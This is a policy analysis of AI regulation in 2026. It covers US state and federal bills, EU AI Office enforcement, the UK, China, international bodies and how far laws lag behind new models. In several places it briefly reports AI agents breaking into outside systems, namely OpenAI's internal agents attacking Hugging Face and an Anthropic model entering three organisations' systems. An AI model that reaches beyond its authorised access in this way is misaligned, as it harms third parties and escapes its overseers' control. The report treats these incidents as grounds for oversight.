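SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The developer also has to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the law would have required a report only on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way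 that greatly increased the danger.

The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. At its late-March revenue rate, Anthropic earned that much in less than 20 minutes, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters a large developer more than the fine. The attorney general would also have to show which promise the company broke. A promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not count, because the company has a separate document for its California duties.

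New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. But the final law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

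Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. A federal bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the three states' laws as closely related.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws through preemption, but it has twice refused to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, House Republicans failed to attach a similar ban to the defence bill, according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

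President Trump then tried to achieve some of this without Congress. He cannot repeal state laws by decree, so Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some of their funding from the $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts.

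A White House letter had a clearer effect in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, had proposed a frontier safety law similar to California's, and a House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group.

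The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies need one set of rules for all 50 states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its economist expects nearly all of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, so the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

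CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. This is a reasonable worry about laws on chatbots or hiring software, but a weaker one about frontier safety laws, because few small businesses will ever do a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Such a run costs about $140 million if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

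Opponents of preemption worry that federal rules may be weak or out of date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia criticised a proposed three-year freeze on some state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, favours a federal minimum standard that states may exceed.

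### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a national AI law in June 2026. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft and introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July.

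The July version sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
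| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Give a licensed verification organisation access to records at any time |

The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verification organisation assesses whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 leaves that judgement to the developer. A developer would still choose and pay its verifier, but the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards.

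The bill's definition of an incident is also wider than California's. It covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The bill is less flexible about which developers it covers. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only a new law could bring the company under these rules.

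Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only with a new finding. The order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, and Commerce would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Violating the order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, about 12 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue in late March.

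Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the Fable letter in June. The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still be able to send another letter by saying it was acting on different grounds, such as military intelligence. The Fable controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of similar length could expire before a judge ruled.

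On 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite of the most disputed clause. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and it targeted the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The rewrite would instead set a minimum standard and allow stricter state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

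*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in the full House in December. By early December the House had not voted on the bill, and Trahan had not released the full text of her version. All unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again.

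### What the new majorities can do

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoes a bill, they need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

Even a popular bill can fail under these rules. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would tell state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57 to 43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

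Democrats also disagree about what they want. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on preemption or on whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

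Investigations are much easier than passing laws. A House committee with a Democratic majority can subpoena documents and witnesses without Republican votes or Trump's signature. In 2027 Congress is therefore more likely to find out what developers and Commerce officials have done than to change the rules they work under. The main exception is the chip restrictions that both parties want in the defence bill.

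### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how they built it, tell companies that build products with it what it can and cannot do, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these extra duties.

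The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce them. It can inspect a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $900 million, 900 times California's maximum for one violation.

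The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls the requests legally binding and dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". That label probably makes little difference, because the Commission can fine a model provider under the Act for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer.

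In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the information requests. The AI Office had found that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

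Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. The Commission could reply that both companies sell other models in Europe and must show that they can control them. Its case would be stronger if one of the models involved was already on sale. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen also said a company should not release a system it considers very dangerous. But the Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before its release, so the developer decides first.

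By early December, the AI Office had not announced any fine or withdrawal of a general-purpose model. A ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The EU has also delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July, moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay helps companies that sell these systems but does not change what frontier developers have to do.

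An enforcement order can change a company's product, as an older European case shows. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used a general privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. ChatGPT returned with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and these changes outlasted the block. The risk for European regulators is that a company may instead withhold its products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models.

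### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has some of the best government testers of frontier models but no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before release because Anthropic agreed. The institute cannot require developers to give it access, and it cannot block a release whatever it finds. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the government had no frontier AI bill on its list of planned bills.

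British regulators can still act under general laws. In January 2026, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of the social network X under the Online Safety Act because users were creating sexualised images of real people with xAI's Grok, which runs on X. Within days, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. Several other governments had also objected, so the change can't be attributed to Ofcom alone.

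In China, a company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public. The company first tests the model under a national standard, which calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The company then submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can ask for changes or withhold registration. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. The tests deal heavily with political content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

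The Cyberspace Administration is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission. A company has little prospect of defeating it in court, whereas a separate regulator such as the AI Office has to defend its fines there and can act only within the AI Act. The party-state also has other ways to influence companies. State investors hold 1 per cent of a key ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board, and in 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start.

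Chinese officials can therefore often get what they want without a formal decision. As new rules on humanlike AI companions approached in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom agents rather than test what the rules would allow, the South China Morning Post reported. Outsiders rarely learn what officials ask for in private, so it is hard to tell how much officials influence what Chinese developers train.

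### Attorneys general, the FTC and courts

State attorneys general have influenced OpenAI's structure more than any legislature has. OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise its non-profit. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI abandoned a plan to end the non-profit's control over its business.

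The two attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring that October, on several conditions besides the safety committee's right to halt a release. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, although he can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance. The attorneys general negotiated these terms privately, case by case, which resembles executive discretion, but they could go to court if OpenAI broke its commitments. No such agreement covers Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI.

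The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from companies and sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it cannot license models. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had not announced a result by early December. If it finds that a developer exaggerated its product's safety, it could seek an order that binds the company for up to 20 years.

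Private lawsuits have changed safeguards too. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI published plans for better protections on the day of the lawsuit and introduced parental controls about a month later, before any trial. Press coverage and an FTC inquiry into chatbots added to the pressure, so the lawsuit was probably one cause among several.

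Courts have had less effect on developers' choice of training data. In a case brought by authors, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of millions of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The sum was a record for a copyright case, but equals about 18 days of the company's revenue at its late March 2026 rate. Other developers can also infer from the ruling that a judge may accept the training itself if they pay for the books.

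### The November 2026 elections

More than half of voters in exit polls by NBC and CBS News said data centres had influenced their choice. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 per cent in NBC's poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted Republican.

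The polls therefore measure opposition to data centres better than they measure how many votes the issue changed. People tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks specifically about it. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

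*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres and reports that voters chose restrictions in all but one. Another count has 47 measures and 44 defeats for data centres, with two results still open. More than half of Trapnell's 41 were in Ohio, which already had 125 local moratoriums (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Eleven of the Ohio measures were bans, which won about 73 per cent of the vote on average. In Piqua, voters also removed three commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*).

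State elections may matter more than these local votes. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a moratorium on construction, and Amy Acton in Ohio has proposed a conditional one. The new governors may not get everything they want. Maine's legislature voted in 2026 to pause construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*.

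Most voters who want less data centre construction are worried about electricity bills, water and noise. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) found that people in several communities worried about what they would have to cut if their bills kept rising. Many also dislike AI itself, and 64 per cent of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast. But no ballot measure let voters decide which models a developer trains or releases.

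### Do local limits slow national compute growth?

Local limits on data centres have probably not slowed frontier AI development so far, and even a strict moratorium in Texas would delay it by weeks rather than years. Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU, so a ban passed in November 2026 can have little effect on the computing power available in 2027. Developers can also move, so one town's ban often means only that they have to find another site, unless neighbouring towns adopt bans too.

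Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate cited by Free Press Journal, so a moratorium there could affect national computing power. The size of the effect depends on how much of that capacity the moratorium blocks and how much moves to other states. The estimates below assume that national computing power would otherwise triple every year and that every site has equally good chips.

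| What happens | Planned US capacity lost | Delay in computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas blocks half its planned capacity, and half of that moves elsewhere | 6% | About three weeks |
| Texas blocks half, and none of it moves | 12.5% | About six weeks |
| States with half of all planned capacity block half of theirs, and none of it moves | 25% | About three months |

These are upper estimates in one respect, because they treat all capacity in 2030 as new, although data centres already running would keep running. The delay would be longer if growth slowed. With a doubling every year, the 12.5 per cent loss would cause a delay of about ten weeks. The chip shortage also reduces the effect, since Nvidia can send chips meant for a blocked site to another with power and space.

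A single company could lose much more time than the country as a whole. OpenAI is counting on a large campus in Ohio, where the campaign group Conserve Ohio wants voters to decide in 2027 on a constitutional amendment against data centres above 25 megawatts. Twenty-five megawatts is enough to run and cool roughly 18,000 H100s, far below what OpenAI already uses. The data centre industry already has doubts about the state. Brad Tietz, who represents the industry in the Midwest, said in WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* that members have "a lot of questions about Ohio's attractiveness".

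## What can international bodies decide?

No international body can currently order a developer to test, delay or withdraw a model. A developer can move a data centre away from a town that opposes it and withhold a product from a country with strict rules. International rules would leave it fewer places to go.

| Body | Who sits in it | What it can adopt | Whom it binds | Main results on frontier AI |
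| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Resolutions | All UN members, if the Council so decides | A briefing in September 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A yearly report | Nobody | Members in place since February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and researchers | A summary by the co-chairs | Nobody | First session scheduled for July 2026 |
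| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Statements and codes | Nobody | Hiroshima code (2023), Évian statement (2026) |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and pledges | Nobody | Seoul commitments (2024), New Delhi declaration (2026) |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others can join its treaty | Treaties | States that ratify | AI convention (2024) |
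| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Joint tests and methods | Nobody | Three joint testing exercises by mid-2025 |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Understandings | Nobody, as far as is known | An agreed channel for reporting incidents |

### The United Nations

The Security Council has far more legal power than it has used on AI. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The Council could in principle require countries to license large training runs in the same way. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the Council about the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. No binding resolution is known to have followed. The United States and China can each veto one, and President Trump opposes "any form of globalist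 regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The UN's two specialised AI bodies have no decision-making power. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel publishes an annual summary of research, but under its mandate it cannot cover military AI or prescribe policies. Governments then discuss the summary at the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

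The United States opposed even this, voting against the panel's members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has given up little by supporting the UN so far, because neither body can restrict a Chinese developer.

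### A treaty, a series of summits and a network of testers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, and must consider banning uses that don't. They must apply it to public authorities but can choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty exempts national security and most research before release, so it would probably not have covered the internal OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. It takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, a threshold it had not met by the end of 2025. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified. For EU countries, the EU's AI Act already places more specific duties on developers.

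The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits have focused more on investment and economic development. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris in February 2025. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, supported the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, but its measures are voluntary. Leading developers also promised in New Delhi to share statistics on how people use their models and to test them in more languages, but neither promise restricts the release of models. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

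Government testers have their own network, which started in November 2024 with institutes from countries including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, because small differences in set-up or language can change a score. The network has no right of access to unreleased models, so each institute relies on its own agreements with developers.

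### What the G7 agreed in Évian

On 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in Évian, France. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) calls it only the second formal session with business leaders at a G7 summit, after one with internet executives in 2011. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were due to attend, along with the heads of smaller developers such as Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026) also lists the leaders of Brazil, India, Kenya and several other non-G7 countries as planned guests.

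Five days earlier, the US Commerce Department's letter had led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. WOKV (2026) reports that this overshadowed the discussion. French President Emmanuel Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Altman called for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and said that safety should not be left to technology companies.

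The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme could have spared some foreign users the June shutdown, but the US government would still decide who counts as trusted.

The written result was one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). It asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. It also asks a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the statement. It creates no forum of the kind Altman wanted and places no duty on developers.

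The G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto argues that Évian's digital commitments were few but substantial. Their paragraph on frontier AI does not support this, because it is mostly a request for officials to keep talking. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes the AI companies at the summit as "quasi-diplomatic players", with almost the same standing as national leaders. That is a fair description of their role at the summit lunch, which most of the world's governments did not attend.

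### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have most of the world's leading AI developers, so an agreement between them could matter more than one among all other countries. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had met on AI once before, in Geneva in 2024, when Biden was president.

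The new talks are part of the trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place during the September round in the United States. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed there that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but that chip export controls were not up for negotiation. Negotiators could therefore agree on AI safety without first settling their largest technology dispute. But the talks may suffer if the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, breaks down.

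After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
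| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). More importantly, neither text defines an incident or specifies how quickly one government must tell the other about one.

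It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the exchange for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the two countries discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government is known to have published an account of a session on 27 November or of any testing methods they shared.

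Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but then spoke of "major" military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule covering only major operations might still allow a single drone to select its own target. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

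### Did any commitment change what developers do?

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the best evidence that an international promise can change company behaviour. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four more joined later, all promising to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 were signatories, which puts compliance at 60 per cent. The eight signatories without one included Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

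Three of the 12, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so their frameworks are not evidence that the promise had an effect. The other nine published theirs afterwards. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did so in the first half of February 2025, just before the deadline or on the day the Paris summit opened. No law required these documents at the time. The EU was already drafting its code of practice, which may have encouraged some companies. But Meta later refused to sign that code, so for Meta at least, the Seoul deadline is the more likely reason.

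The promise had less effect on what the frameworks contained. xAI's document was a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six. Google already had a framework, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied.

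The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic signed this, then dropped its own policy's promise to pause in February 2026. It can argue that it remains free to pause and so has not broken the Seoul promise. The summits have no permanent staff to question the company about this and no penalty to impose.

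The G7's Hiroshima process is less demanding. Its 2023 code lists 11 actions, such as testing models and reporting their limits, and since 2025 companies have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about these actions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers but does not verify them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Of the five best-known frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered, while Meta and xAI did not. The three that answered already published much of this information elsewhere, so it is hard to identify anything they changed because of the process.

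### States without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and no seat in the smaller international groups. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, while only the seven G7 members took part in all of them. The UN appeals to the other countries because each has a vote in the General Assembly, even though that vote cannot oblige a developer to do anything.

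For these countries, access to models is often more urgent than limits on training. The Fable 5 shutdown showed that a decision in Washington can cut off a hospital in Nairobi as well as a ministry in Paris. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) describes growing European calls for technological independence. China offers another route to access. In July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese open-weight models also protect users from a sudden shutdown, but countries that use them still depend on Chinese companies for the next version.

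A few countries without a leading developer have influence through the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands with ASML and South Korea with Samsung and SK Hynix. One Dutch licensing decision can have more effect than a declaration with nearly 90 supporters. Most other countries, including Kenya, have no comparable influence.

### Can evidence and norms work without force?

Supporters of these bodies can reply that binding rules usually come only after governments have agreed on the facts and companies have tried out the methods. Safety frameworks followed this path from company practice to law. The Seoul summit spread the existing idea of a framework to companies that had not published one, and probably made it easier for legislators to treat frameworks as normal practice.

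Shared testing can also change a product directly. In 2025, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The American team found a way to take control of systems that the agent could reach, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The institutes had no power to order the fix. But the repair was cheap and clearly in OpenAI's interest, so the case is weak evidence of what the company would do if a test showed the need for a long and costly delay.

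The US-China channel could be useful without binding anyone. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could correct the mistake, but only if American officials knew what had happened. No general federal law requires developers to tell them.

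## How much faster do models move than laws?

The FRONTIER Act would make developers report such incidents. The draft that led to it came out on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Five days later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record on a widely used index of AI capability. Newer models had broken that record by early September, and by December neither chamber of Congress had voted on the bill.

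### How often a new model takes the lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Many of these records were set by tiny margins. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although each score is uncertain by several points. For June 2026, the earlier of two editions of the index puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro just ahead of Fable 5, and the later one reverses the order.

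The rise in the score is a steadier measure than the number of records. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year.

Prices change quickly too. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a different index. Less than 11 weeks after the original GPT-6 Astra was released, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched it at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Sol set no record, but it made the performance of what had recently been the best model affordable to many more people.

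### Five years for the EU's rules

Regulatory lag is the time from the day a rule is proposed to the day it can be enforced. For the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, it was 1,929 days, or about five years and three months.

| Stage | Ended on | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the Commission's proposal (21 April 2021) to signature | 13 June 2024 | 1,149 |
| From signature to entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 49 |
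| From entry into force to the first duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 366 |
| From those duties to enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 365 |

Developers set a new record on 13 days in the two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement, raising the top score from 130 to about 162. Eighteen models released on those days beat the previous record. Seven records remain if each must be at least three points above the last one counted.

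The full 1,929 days overstate how long the EU took to regulate frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later. Negotiators settled those rules, including the compute threshold, in December 2023. The lag from then was about 967 days.

### How long other rules took

| Rule | First public text to adoption | Adoption to enforcement | Total |
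| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 1,149 days | 780 days | 1,929 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | About 290 days | About 377 days | About 667 days |
| California's SB 53 | 265 days | 94 days | 359 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Up to a year for the main duties | Unknown |
| BIS chip rule of October 2022 | No public draft | Up to 14 days | Up to 14 days |
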